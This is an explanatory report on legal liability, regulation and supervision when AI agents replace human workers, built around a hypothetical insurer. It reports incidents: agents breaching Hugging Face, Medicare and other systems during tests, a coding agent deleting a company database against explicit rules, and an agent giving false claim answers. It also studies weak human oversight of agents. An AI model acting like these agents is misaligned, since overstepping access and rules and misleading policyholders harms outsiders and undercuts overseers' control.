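Some of the other factors have little to do with purpose. Being hard to explain, for example, does not make an agent more likely to have been pursuing a goal. It is a better reason to make the company prove what happened than to conclude that the act was intentional. The factors also leave the court to choose between the insurer, which benefited from the false answers, and the developer, which may have trained the agent to close claims quickly. As Lee and colleagues note, the five factors are not yet a recognized legal test.

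### The 2026 breaches

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test and without direct human instruction. Soon after, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security tests. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company can be liable for such an incident under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) observes that it would have been a crime if a person had knowingly done the same thing.

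Under the reasoning in the Perplexity case, an agent is a tool and the person using it is the one who enters a computer. If that reasoning applies, a developer that was testing its own model entered Hugging Face's computers. But the CFAA also requires the entry to be intentional, and if the developer's engineers only meant to run a test, no employee had the necessary intention. An intruder can be liable for damage it did not mean to cause, but only if the intrusion itself was intentional. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that the hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents.

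The subcommittee held its hearing on September 30. The chairman, Senator Josh Hawley, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hawley's view of liability was "if you break it, you pay for it", and he used the hearing to promote the bill described earlier on hacking by AI agents. His call for new AI rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

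A lawsuit may test the question of intention sooner. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" but accepts that the breach was serious, Liu reports. The group relies on California's computer-access law, which covers people who "knowingly" enter a computer without permission, so OpenAI can argue that it did not know. That argument would be weaker if a similar test led to another breach, because OpenAI now knows what its models can do.

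Other officials have tried to deal with such agents without changing the rules on intention. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced after OpenAI's disclosure, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). A company without that ability would break the law whatever it intended. Baker McKenzie reports that an executive order of June 2026 directed the Department of Justice to give priority to prosecuting AI-enabled hacking. But the order targets people who use agents for a criminal or unlawful purpose, so it does little about a breach that nobody planned.

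### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to public and non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI did not tell the government until September.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Albanese considered the direct effects minor. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that emails and text messages later showed delays in Canberra too.

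Much of the criticism concerned what OpenAI's staff did after the breach, and that question doesn't depend on the agent's intention. People at the company decided when to tell the government, and a court could examine what they knew and why they waited. A law requiring companies to report such breaches promptly could therefore punish a delay even if it could not punish the breach.

### The FTC chairman on "rogue" agents

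Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, rejects the idea that AI agents go rogue. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when a person tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody wonders what to do about the tool. He added that when companies had claimed that a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

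Days later, news reports confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. The agency planned to seek information and testimony from executives, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*.

The FTC's main statute suits AI agents better than the CFAA does. It bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and the agency does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. The 300 false answers about water damage would be deceptive if they were likely to mislead reasonable policyholders about something important to them. State regulators would probably handle that case, because federal law leaves most insurance regulation to the states. The FTC can also act against a company that breaks its public promises, and Zweifel-Keegan expects it to watch the safety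 commitments that leading AI developers made at the White House that week.

Ferguson's account of the audit trails is too simple for some incidents. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small software company, in about nine seconds. Nobody had told it to do so. Brinsa points out that the agent broke explicit safety rules PocketOS had given it but never exceeded its access. The better argument for holding a company responsible is that its staff decided what the agent could access.

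Ferguson's remarks are also not law, and his record suggests a limit to them. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that a company is not liable merely because its customers could misuse its product, unless it knows or has reason to know that they will. The FTC canceled its order against Rytr in December 2025. Under Ferguson's approach, the FTC could hold OpenAI responsible for a test that OpenAI ran itself. It would have a harder case against the insurer's developer if the insurer had told the AI agent to mislead policyholders without the developer's knowledge.

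## Supervising an agent that is called an employee

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was worried about companies blaming an AI agent when they talk to regulators. Describing software as a person may also affect the employees who check its work. The insurer relies on its ten remaining handlers to approve the agent's claims, and it must decide whether to give the agent a name, a job title and a place on the organization chart. The insurer is responsible for the agent's mistakes whatever it calls the agent, but handlers will miss more of them if the label leads them to check less carefully.

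### How common the practice is

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures, from a survey of 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of the respondents, 31% said their leaders present AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on an organization or workflow chart.

These are shares of managers, not of companies. A research firm recruited the managers from a network of experts, and a fifth of them worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees, where such charts were more common. The share of all employers that have such charts is probably lower.

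### The experiment

In January 2026, the researchers gave the managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers got budget reports and human resources managers got job descriptions. The documents were identical for everyone in the same field, but the researchers randomly varied what they said about the author:

- an AI tool that the manager had recently started using;
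- an "AI employee" named ALEX-3, which had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's organization chart;
- a human employee named Alex, who had also reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the chart.

The final analysis covers 813 managers. The main measure of their work is the F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors they caught with the share of their corrections that were right, and is 1 for a perfect reviewer.

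Managers could then ask for a second reviewer. Almost all of them did when asking didn't affect their reward tickets, so the researchers also offered a version in which it did. A manager who asked won three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more. Finally, the managers divided responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the company's leaders.

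The table compares the two AI labels. Each figure for the AI employee is the average for the tool plus the estimated effect of the label.

| Result | All managers: tool | All managers: AI employee | Agents already on charts: tool | Agents already on charts: AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Planted errors caught | 41% | 41% | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for a second review, with stakes | 46% | 48% | 50% | 72% |
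| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 59% | 58% | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 14% | 17% | 19% | 27% |

Across all managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on the main outcomes. It mattered only for managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organization charts. For them, the AI employee label cut the F1 score by about 16%, raised requests for a second review by about 44%, and moved eight or nine percentage points of responsibility from the manager to the system. The human employee label had no such effect, so the word "employee" alone does not explain the result.

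Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers see a tool's output as their own work but an employee's output as somebody else's. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that one manager told the researchers that when their company's agent, Kevin, gets something wrong, people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" They are blaming an agent that nobody can discipline or hold responsible.

The low scores under every label should worry the insurer more than the label itself. Managers who thought they were checking a tool's work still missed 59% of the planted errors. They were short of time, as are many people who approve an agent's work.

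### How much the subgroup result can support

The subgroup of managers whose companies had agents on their charts is small. If it made up 23% of the 813 managers, it contained about 190 people, or just over 60 for each label. The "employee" label lowered their F1 scores by 0.084 more than it lowered other managers' scores, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.16, so the true difference could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate.

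If the label affected both groups equally, chance would produce a gap this large in F1 scores about three times in 100, and the gap in requests for review about four times in 1,000. The shift in responsibility is weaker evidence, because chance would produce it six to eight times in 100. The March draft also divides managers by daily AI use, industry and company size, and reports four outcomes for each division. With 16 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if there were no real differences.

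A subgroup result is more convincing if the researchers said beforehand that they would look for it. The study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), says the researchers balanced the three groups by field, frequency of reviewing and AI use, but does not mention organization charts. The full analysis plan is not public. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Heil, 2026), a blog post about a later version of the paper, says the split by organization charts was not the main one the researchers had registered.

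The researchers assigned the labels at random, but not which companies had agents on their charts. Managers at companies that did tended to be more junior, and those companies tended to be larger and may differ in other ways. The experiment therefore cannot show that putting an agent on a chart makes managers careless.

The extra requests for review are not clearly a failure either, because most people in the subgroup probably caught fewer than half of the errors and so were usually right to ask for help. The AI employee label increased by about 17 percentage points the share of people whose decision about asking for help matched their performance. The study did not follow the documents to a second reviewer, so it cannot show whether the final versions were worse.

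### What the popular summaries left out

Many accounts applied the subgroup result to managers in general. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, published by BCG, the consulting firm where three of the four researchers work, says managers identified 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, but does not mention the subgroup. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* makes the same mistake and also misreports 23% of managers as 23% of firms.

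*Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that managers assigned the AI employee were 7% more concerned about losing their jobs and had 10% less trust in how their company would use AI. But in the March draft, the experiment found no effect on job insecurity. The draft links employee-like language to insecurity and lower trust using the survey, which compares companies whose leaders talk about AI differently. Those companies may have given their staff other reasons to worry.

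The paper's subtitle has changed at least twice since March, but its main findings are nearly the same. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which reports the subgroup correctly, gives the same 16% for the July version. Heil gives 17% for the latest version and says its authors call the pattern a "hot potato" effect. No journal appears to have published the paper yet.

### A role without an employee's title

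Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, seems to recommend the opposite approach. In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (2026), he argues that companies get more from agents when they manage them more like employees. He recommends giving each agent a job description, a human supervisor and regular evaluations, and treating it like an intern until it has proved itself. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise’s New Hire Is an AI Agent* says the job description should state where the agent's authority ends and when it must ask a person.

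Most of this advice concerns what the agent may do and who checks it, which a company can decide without calling the agent an employee. *To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members* (Telang, Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer service representative whose payment system blocks refunds above $500. If the company runs its agent through a shared account with broad access, the agent might issue a $5,000 credit in one step. The solution is to give the agent its own login with the same $500 limit, which works equally well whether the login is "Sam" or "claims-agent-01".

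Fuller also advises companies to name their agents so that employees can discuss them in concrete terms. A name such as "storm claims agent" would do that without implying that the agent is a colleague. Matthew Kropp, one of the experiment's researchers, doesn't oppose names or charts either. He told Rogelberg that companies using them should expect people's behavior to change and should manage the effects.

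A chart can make human responsibility clearer. Fortune (2026) describes one at ClickUp, a software company, that lists every agent beside its human owner. The owner must make sure the agent works as intended, and the agent messages the owner when it needs information.

Calling an agent an employee can cause trouble by itself. In 2024, Lattice, which sells human resources software, announced that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like people. Rogelberg reports that Lattice, which had laid off 15% of its human staff, withdrew some of the software's "rights" after a backlash. Lattice could have given its agents training, goals and a supervisor without presenting them as staff.

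The evidence for managing agents this way is mostly professional experience, and one of the three people behind the refund example, Raja Iqbal, founded a company that sells an agent platform. The experiment does not resolve the question because ALEX-3 had both an employee's title and a defined role, so their effects cannot be separated. A better test would give every manager the same description of the agent's duties and limits, but call it an employee in only half the cases.

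### Why careful checking is hard under any label

Avoiding the word "employee" will not make an agent's supervisors careful. In a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 recruiters assessed job applications with help from AI. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse AI.

In Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that more reliable AI makes it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. If a ten-minute check costs the insurer $6, finding each error costs $60 when one claim in ten is wrong and $6,000 when one in 1,000 is wrong. At the lower error rate, a handler who skips the checks will also rarely be caught.

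*Delegation and Verification under AI* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of a worker who weighs the effort of checking AI output against the benefits. In the model, small differences in how well workers can verify the output lead to very different behavior. Some workers stop checking because it isn't worth the effort to them, even though their employer would want them to continue.

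Outsiders may still blame the human. In a 2020 study led by Edmond Awad, people read about fatal crashes in which a person and a computer shared control of the car. When only one had made an error, people blamed that one more. When both had made errors, people blamed the computer less than they would have blamed a human in the same position. A handler may therefore feel that a bad payment was the agent's fault while the policyholder blames the handler.

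### A procedure for the insurer

The insurer should first name one person, such as its claims manager, as the agent's owner. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* (2026) warns that naming an owner on paper achieves little if the system still decides how to pursue its goal. The owner therefore needs the power to pause the agent, lower its limits and reject a new model. The owner should also approve the rules the agent applies, such as what counts as gradual water damage. Each handler remains responsible for the claims they approve.

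The handlers also need enough time. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for telling users of its agent "you're always in control" because the agent asks permission before important actions. A person who gets hundreds of such requests a day has little control. The insurer could require two levels of review:

- **Every claim.** A handler spends ten minutes comparing the payment with the policy and the evidence of loss.
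- **One claim in ten.** A handler spends a further hour deciding the claim without seeing the agent's answer, then compares the two. This covers all denials and the largest payments, plus a random sample of the rest.

For 24,000 claims, this takes 6,400 hours a year, about a third of the ten handlers' paid time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that a company needs to know how many agents one person can oversee without getting too tired or making too many errors. The insurer can find out by comparing the handlers' accuracy at the beginning and end of a shift.

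A handler should be able to request a second review only after finishing the first and writing down what is uncertain. The second reviewer should be able to send the claim on only to the owner. A numerical cap on requests would be a mistake because it would discourage handlers with good reason to doubt a claim. However, if requests rose from 50% to 72% of claims, as they did among managers in the subgroup, the insurer would need 5,280 more reviews a year. At ten minutes each, these would take 880 hours and cost about $32,000.

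The agent should have its own login, and a separate program should check each payment against the limits before any money moves. The logs described earlier should also show how long each review took. Telang and colleagues recommend that companies let an agent act alone only after it has worked well under supervision. The insurer's agent should therefore propose payments for a handler to confirm until the test results justify more freedom.

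When something goes wrong, the incident report should name a human decision so that the owner knows what to fix. For example, "We let the agent apply an exclusion that we had not tested" is more useful than "The agent misread the exclusion," which only describes the error.

### Signs that supervision is failing

The most direct test, described earlier, is for the insurer to add claims with known errors to the queue. The other signs come from ordinary records.

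| What the insurer measures | Sign of failure | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | The rate falls, or differs widely between handlers | Retrain handlers or shorten their queues |
| Time per review | Many approvals take only seconds | Reduce the workload and recheck those claims |
| Changes to the agent's decisions | Handlers change almost nothing, but policyholders win many appeals | Hide the agent's answer in more reviews |
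| Requests for a second review | They rise while the first reviewer's notes get shorter | Send incomplete reviews back |
| Incident reports | They blame the agent and name no human decision | Have the owner rewrite them |

The insurer should not rely on handlers to report the problem. According to Confluence (2026), the software company Glean surveyed 6,000 workers, and 69% of those who used AI admitted passing on work they could not stand behind, such as work they could not explain. These workers had little reason to tell their managers.

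Small samples can also mislead. If handlers catch 80% of 200 planted errors in a quarter, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way, so a real seven-point fall, the size of the drop in the subgroup, could easily go unnoticed for several quarters.

The insurer could use the same method to test whether the label matters in its own office. It could show each handler some claims marked "prepared by claims software" and others marked "prepared by Sam, your AI colleague", and compare how many planted errors they catch under each label. It would need about 600 errors per label to have an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point difference, so the test might take a year. If the insurer doesn't want to wait, it can leave Sam off the chart, since the label adds nothing to the agent's controls.

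## How the rules together affect the decision to deploy

If the insurer considers only cost, it will deploy the agent when the agent is cheaper than the 50 handlers, including what the insurer would have to pay for the harm each causes. Payroll tax makes the handlers more expensive, and the agent is cheaper for the insurer if policyholders bear some of the harm it causes. In this example, the difference in liability matters far more than the tax.

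### The insurer's comparison

The insurer deploys the agent if A + sH is less than W + T + E, where:

- A is the agent's fee plus a year's share of the set-up cost;
- H is the harm the agent causes to outsiders in a year;
- s is the share of that harm the insurer pays for;
- W is the handlers' wages and benefits;
- T is the employer's payroll tax on the wages;
- E is the harm the handlers cause to outsiders in a year.

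The formula assumes that the insurer pays for all the harm its handlers cause. It leaves out income tax because the insurer can deduct wages, fees and ordinary damages alike.

The handlers cost $3,829,500 a year, including $229,500 of payroll tax. Suppose their mistakes also cost policyholders $300,000 a year, which brings the total to $4,129,500. The agent costs $1.4 million. If the insurer has to pay for all the agent's harm, it will deploy the agent as long as that harm stays below $2,729,500 a year, about nine times the harm the handlers cause.

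That limit is a little too high for society. Payroll tax is a transfer, so when the insurer avoids it, the government loses as much as the insurer gains. Without counting the tax saving, the limit is $2.5 million. An insurer whose agent causes $2.6 million of harm a year would still deploy it, even though society loses $100,000 a year.

If the insurer pays for only half the harm, the limit doubles to $5,459,000. An agent that causes $5 million of harm would save the insurer $229,500 a year and leave society $2.5 million worse off.

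The table changes one rule at a time.

| Situation | Most harm the insurer will accept in a year |
|---|---|
| Payroll tax applies and the insurer pays for all the agent's harm | $2,729,500 |
| No payroll tax on the handlers | $2,500,000 |
| Texas sales tax on the agent's fee | $2,669,500 |
| A 3% AI tax, passed on by the developer | $2,693,500 |
| Severance of $1.25 million, spread over three years | $2,312,800 |
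| The insurer pays for 90% of the agent's harm | $3,032,800 |
| The insurer pays for 50% | $5,459,000 |
| The insurer pays for 25% | $10,918,000 |

Letting the insurer avoid paying for a tenth of the harm moves the limit more than abolishing the payroll tax would. Severance on the German scale also has a larger effect than the payroll tax.

But many agents fall below every limit in the table. If the insurer's agent caused $600,000 of harm, twice as much as the handlers, the insurer would deploy it under all eight sets of rules. Liability would then mainly affect how carefully the insurer ran it. Suppose extra checks would cost $100,000 a year and prevent $150,000 of harm. An insurer that pays for all the harm would buy them, but one that pays for half would not, because it would save only $75,000.

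### When the tax matters more

The payroll tax matters more when the agent costs nearly as much as the people. If the agent cost $3.8 million a year, the limit would be $100,000 with full liability and no payroll tax. Adding the tax alone would raise the limit to $329,500, while letting the insurer pay for only half the harm would instead raise it to $200,000. An agent that caused as much harm as the handlers would be worth deploying only because of the tax. Acemoglu and colleagues are concerned with these cases.

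With half liability, the two effects are equal when the agent costs about $3.67 million. At the original cost of $1.4 million, the tax has the larger effect only if the insurer pays for more than about 92% of the harm.

The $2.5 million limit also depends on what the handlers do next. If payroll tax mostly lowers pay, as Michel argues, a handler who finds another $60,000 job does work there worth $64,590. Society gets that work only if the first insurer lets the handler go, so the correct limit is $2,729,500 and the tax has not distorted the decision. If ten of the handlers instead spent a year without work, and their free time was worth nothing to them, the limit for that year would be lower by $720,000, the value of the work society would lose.

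### Harm that nobody pays for

The insurer's share of the harm matters only if policyholders bear the rest. Suppose the agent causes $2 million of harm and the developer pays half. The developer will try to recover that $1 million through its fee. If it succeeds, the agent costs the insurer as much as if the insurer had paid for all the harm.

A shared bill can still give the insurer less reason to be careful. If the developer charges every customer the same price, an insurer that checks the agent's work closely pays for the mistakes of insurers that don't. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) finds, in a theoretical model, that making the company that operates an AI system liable can be desirable only if it leads the company to monitor the system, and that the best rule may change as the technology improves. In the insurer's case, the best rule depends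 on whether its ten remaining handlers can catch the agent's errors.

The law may also hold the wrong person responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a supervisor who approves the last step can be liable while the designer of the system that looked up the wrong information is not. The designer then has too little reason to fix the system.

Policyholders are most likely to bear losses when the insurer was careful, when the law does not compensate a purely financial loss, or when suing would cost more than it is worth. The insurer may still lose in other ways, for example if customers leave or a regulator investigates, so its share of the losses could be higher than the damages it pays.

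### How much to use an agent

Liability affects both how carefully a company does something and how often. Economists call these the level of care and the level of activity. For a driver, speed is a matter of care and the number of trips is the level of activity. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares how the two rules affect each.

Suppose reasonable checks on the agent cost the insurer $8 per conversation, and the mistakes that remain cause an average of $5 of harm. Under strict liability, each conversation costs the insurer $13, so it uses the agent only for questions worth at least $13 to answer. Under negligence, an insurer that makes those checks doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so each conversation costs it only $8. It will therefore let the agent answer a question worth $10, although the conversation costs society $13.

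*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) gives the general result. Let x be the cost of care each time the company does the activity, p(x) the probability of an accident with that much care, and h the harm from an accident. The best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h, and either strict liability or negligence can lead a company to choose it. The company should expand the activity until the benefit of doing it once more falls to x + p(x)h, but under negligence it expands until the benefit falls to x. The excess activity grows with p(x)h, the expected harm that remains despite reasonable care.

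A court could in principle decide that the insurer was negligent to use the agent so much, but it would have to work out how many conversations were worthwhile. That is much harder than deciding whether the insurer should have tested the agent. The problem is likely to be worse for software than for staff, because an insurer can let an agent handle ten times as many conversations without hiring anyone.

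Strict liability can give the people who might be harmed less reason to limit their own risk. A policyholder who knows that the insurer will pay for any mistake has less reason to take an important legal question to a lawyer. Shavell shows that no ordinary liability rule leads both sides to choose the best level of activity, so the choice of rule depends on whose activity is more important to control. Here it is probably the insurer's, because the insurer decides which questions the agent may answer.

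US courts are unlikely to decide on their own initiative to apply strict liability to AI agents. They generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, a restriction Shavell (2018) criticizes in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. Under that test, the argument for strict liability gets weaker as more companies use agents, even though total harm may be growing.

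### Companies that cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Such a person will take part in too many risky activities and may take too little care in each.

Suppose a faulty update to the agent has a 5% chance each year of causing $20 million of harm across all the developer's customers. The developer could cut that chance to 1% by spending $200,000 on testing. The testing would prevent an average of $800,000 of harm a year, so the developer should do it. But if the developer has only $1 million to lose, the testing would reduce its own expected loss by $40,000 a year.

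Strict liability can work less well than negligence here. Under strict liability, testing would save a developer with $4.5 million only $180,000 (4% of $4.5 million), so the developer would skip it. Under negligence, a developer that tests properly owes nothing even if an accident happens, so testing would save it $225,000 (5% of $4.5 million), which is enough to justify the testing. Lawmakers therefore face a trade-off, because negligence gives a poorer company more reason to be careful but lets a careful company use its agent too much.

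A company with few assets also has little reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, if the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that person would never have borne.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence of this problem from studies of environmental liability. Pollution is a different kind of harm, but the incentive does not depend on what caused the damage. A company could also create the problem deliberately by putting its agent in a subsidiary with little money. The hypothetical insurer is more likely to be able to pay than a start-up that develops agents, because regulators require insurers to hold capital.

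### Automation as a way to reduce liability

Diamantis argues in a post for Oxford Law Blogs that weak liability for software rewards companies for automating too soon. Safe algorithms take years to build and test, he writes, and companies should introduce them gradually. But a company looking for a "safe haven" from liability for its employees' misconduct has a reason to skip some of that work.

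Suppose the insurer can deploy the agent now or test it for another six months. Deploying now would gain the insurer about $1.36 million over those six months, before counting any harm the agent causes. If the untested agent would cause $2 million of harm in that time, the insurer will wait if it has to pay for all of the harm, but will deploy immediately if it has to pay for only half.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) makes a similar argument about professional work in *AI and Liability*. He asks why companies would hire human writers, lawyers or doctors if they could avoid liability for the same mistakes by blaming faulty AI. He calls a rule that allowed this "a massive handout to companies".

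Courts have not given companies that handout, and Schneier cites the rulings against Air Canada and Google. Deployers in California can no longer blame the AI, and JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* warns that their other defenses may require testing and monitoring records that many organizations do not keep. The remaining gap is mostly in cases where nobody was careless, the loss is too small to sue over, or the law requires intent, as with the 300 false answers about water damage.

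It is hard to tell how often companies automate for this reason, because the same decision usually saves wages too. An insurer that expects to save $2.4 million a year has enough reason to automate even without a legal advantage.

Diamantis says that treating employees and algorithms equally would remove the incentive to rush, but this may not be enough in the insurer's case. If the insurer pays for half of the harm from either source because many policyholders never sue, the limit is $5,159,000. That is only $300,000 lower than when the insurer pays for half of the agent's harm and all of the handlers'. Equal treatment removes the distortion if the agent and the handlers cause the same amount of harm, but if the agent causes much more, the insurer has to pay for nearly all of the agent's harm before its decision matches society's interest.

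Excessive liability can also keep a safer agent out of use. Suppose that, ignoring tax, an agent cost the same as the handlers and caused $200,000 of harm a year instead of $300,000. If the insurer had to pay for all the agent's harm but only half of the handlers', it would keep the handlers, and policyholders would suffer $100,000 more harm each year. Lyons (2025) argues in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that special penalties for AI will deter companies from adopting it and favor large companies over start-ups and nonprofits.

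Lyons objects to harsher rules for AI than for other conduct, so the objection does not apply to making companies pay equally for mistakes by people and by software. The risk is also smaller when the agent is much cheaper than the handlers. At the insurer's actual prices, damages for an agent that caused $200,000 of harm would have to exceed 13 times that amount before the insurer preferred the handlers.

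### Evidence on how companies respond

The best evidence on payroll tax comes from Norway, where the rate depends on where employees live. In 2004, the government began raising the lower regional rates after a European court ruled against them. *Taxing Labor* (Ku, Schönberg and Schreiner, 2026) compared companies that expected an average increase of 6.1 percentage points with companies that expected almost none. The 5.8-point difference between the groups is not far below the US employer's rate of 7.65%.

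Wages at the affected companies did not fall relative to the others, so the companies bore most of the tax. Employment there fell by about 6%, mainly because they hired fewer people. The share of companies importing automation equipment rose by about two percentage points, from 23%. Only large companies automated more. Ku and colleagues counted a company as large if its yearly wage bill was above about $750,000, so the insurer would easily qualify.

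In 2007 the government unexpectedly reversed the payroll tax increase, but employment had not recovered by 2010. Ku and colleagues suggest that companies had probably changed how they worked. If AI agents also change how companies work, a later payroll tax cut might not bring the handlers' jobs back.

The study is evidence against Michel's view, at least over several years, but does not disprove it, because collective agreements cover much of Norwegian pay and the higher rates were in force for only three years. Employers may also find it easier to pass a tax increase on to workers when it covers a whole country than when it affects some employers more than others. The estimates for automation are imprecise and measure imports of machinery, not software.

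South Korea made a tax change aimed directly at machines when it cut its automation tax credit by about two percentage points, which affected larger companies from 2018. Braun (2026), in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, reports joint research which found that robot installations in Korean industries fell by 28% relative to the same industries in Japan. That is a large response to a cut of this size, and other differences between the two economies may explain part of it.

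The effect on jobs in South Korea is less clear, so a tax that discourages machines may not lead to more hiring. *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of Braun's paper, reported in its summary that affected companies increased employment. Braun's version finds no statistically significant average effect, though employment rose at companies with easier access to money. Companies short of money simply invested less. Braun also cites a study by Kang and colleagues, which found that employment rose by 3.8% at one group of mid-sized companies while earnings per worker fell.

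Research on minimum wages also suggests that the cost of labor affects automation. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026) compares similar US manufacturers on either side of state borders between 1992 and 2021. A 10% increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average. If companies responded in the same proportion to a 7.65% payroll tax, adoption would rise by about 6%. This is only a rough guide for the insurer, whose handlers earn well above the minimum wage.

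All these studies concern physical machines, which take time to buy and install. An insurer can subscribe to an agent within weeks and cancel it later, so it might respond faster to a tax. It might also respond less, because the agent in the example is so much cheaper than the handlers that a few percentage points of tax would not change the decision to deploy it.

Research on AI and employment has not yet filled this gap. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) describes one US study in which industries more exposed to language models gained jobs and pay relative to others, and another in which young workers in exposed occupations lost jobs relative to older ones. As the paper describes them, these studies compare industries or occupations with different exposure to AI and do not test how companies respond to a change in tax or liability.

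There is even less evidence on liability. No study appears to have measured whether companies deploy more AI agents where they are less likely to pay for the harm those agents cause. The closest experiment, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), randomly assigned more than a thousand US managers to read about different proposed AI regulations and asked about their plans for adoption, budgets and hiring. The survey predates today's agents, and the managers were answering hypothetical questions without $2.4 million a year at stake.

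## Ways lawmakers could change who answers

Suppose the insurer tested its agent carefully, and the agent still told the policyholder the wrong deadline. Under current US law, she would probably bear the $40,000 loss. A legislature that wants a different result has four main options. It could keep treating agents as tools but make claims easier to win, treat agents as employees when they cause harm, place legal duties on the software itself, or make some AI systems legal persons with their own money.

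A good rule would pay the injured person, give someone who could have prevented the harm a reason to do so, and be simple enough for courts to apply. It also shouldn't distort a company's choice between people and machines. Lim and Morgan (2024), in *Tort Law and AI*, use the term "tech-impartial" for this last quality. The law should neither encourage nor discourage a new technology that creates the same risk as the old one.

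Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, proposes similar criteria for any rule that makes one party answer for another's algorithm. The rule should produce good outcomes, have a realistic chance of adoption, and promote good programming values, such as making software's decisions explainable. He concludes that most available liability models fail these criteria.

| Option | Does the victim get paid? | Who has a reason to prevent harm? | Can courts apply it? | Does it favor people or machines? |
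|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool treatment with its gaps closed | More often than now, but not for a careful company's rare errors | Deployer and developer, each for its own mistakes | Yes | Machines, slightly |
| Employee for liability only | Yes, if a careful employee would not have made the error | Mainly the deployer | Yes, for work that people also do | Neither |
| Legal duties on the AI system | Only if a human or company is also liable | Mainly the developer | Only with reliable tests of the agent's behavior | Depends on the liability rule |
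| Legal person with its own assets | Up to the value of the assets | The owner, up to the same amount | Yes, but courts still need a standard of care | Machines, if the assets are small |

### Keeping tool treatment and closing its gaps

Lawmakers could change what the policyholder has to prove without changing the agent's legal status. In the earlier example, she had to spend $25,000 on an investigation for a 40% chance of winning $40,000. If the insurer had to prove that it had tested and monitored the agent properly, her costs might fall to $8,000 and her chance of winning might rise to 60%. Her expected recovery of $24,000 would then exceed her costs, so the claim would be worth bringing.

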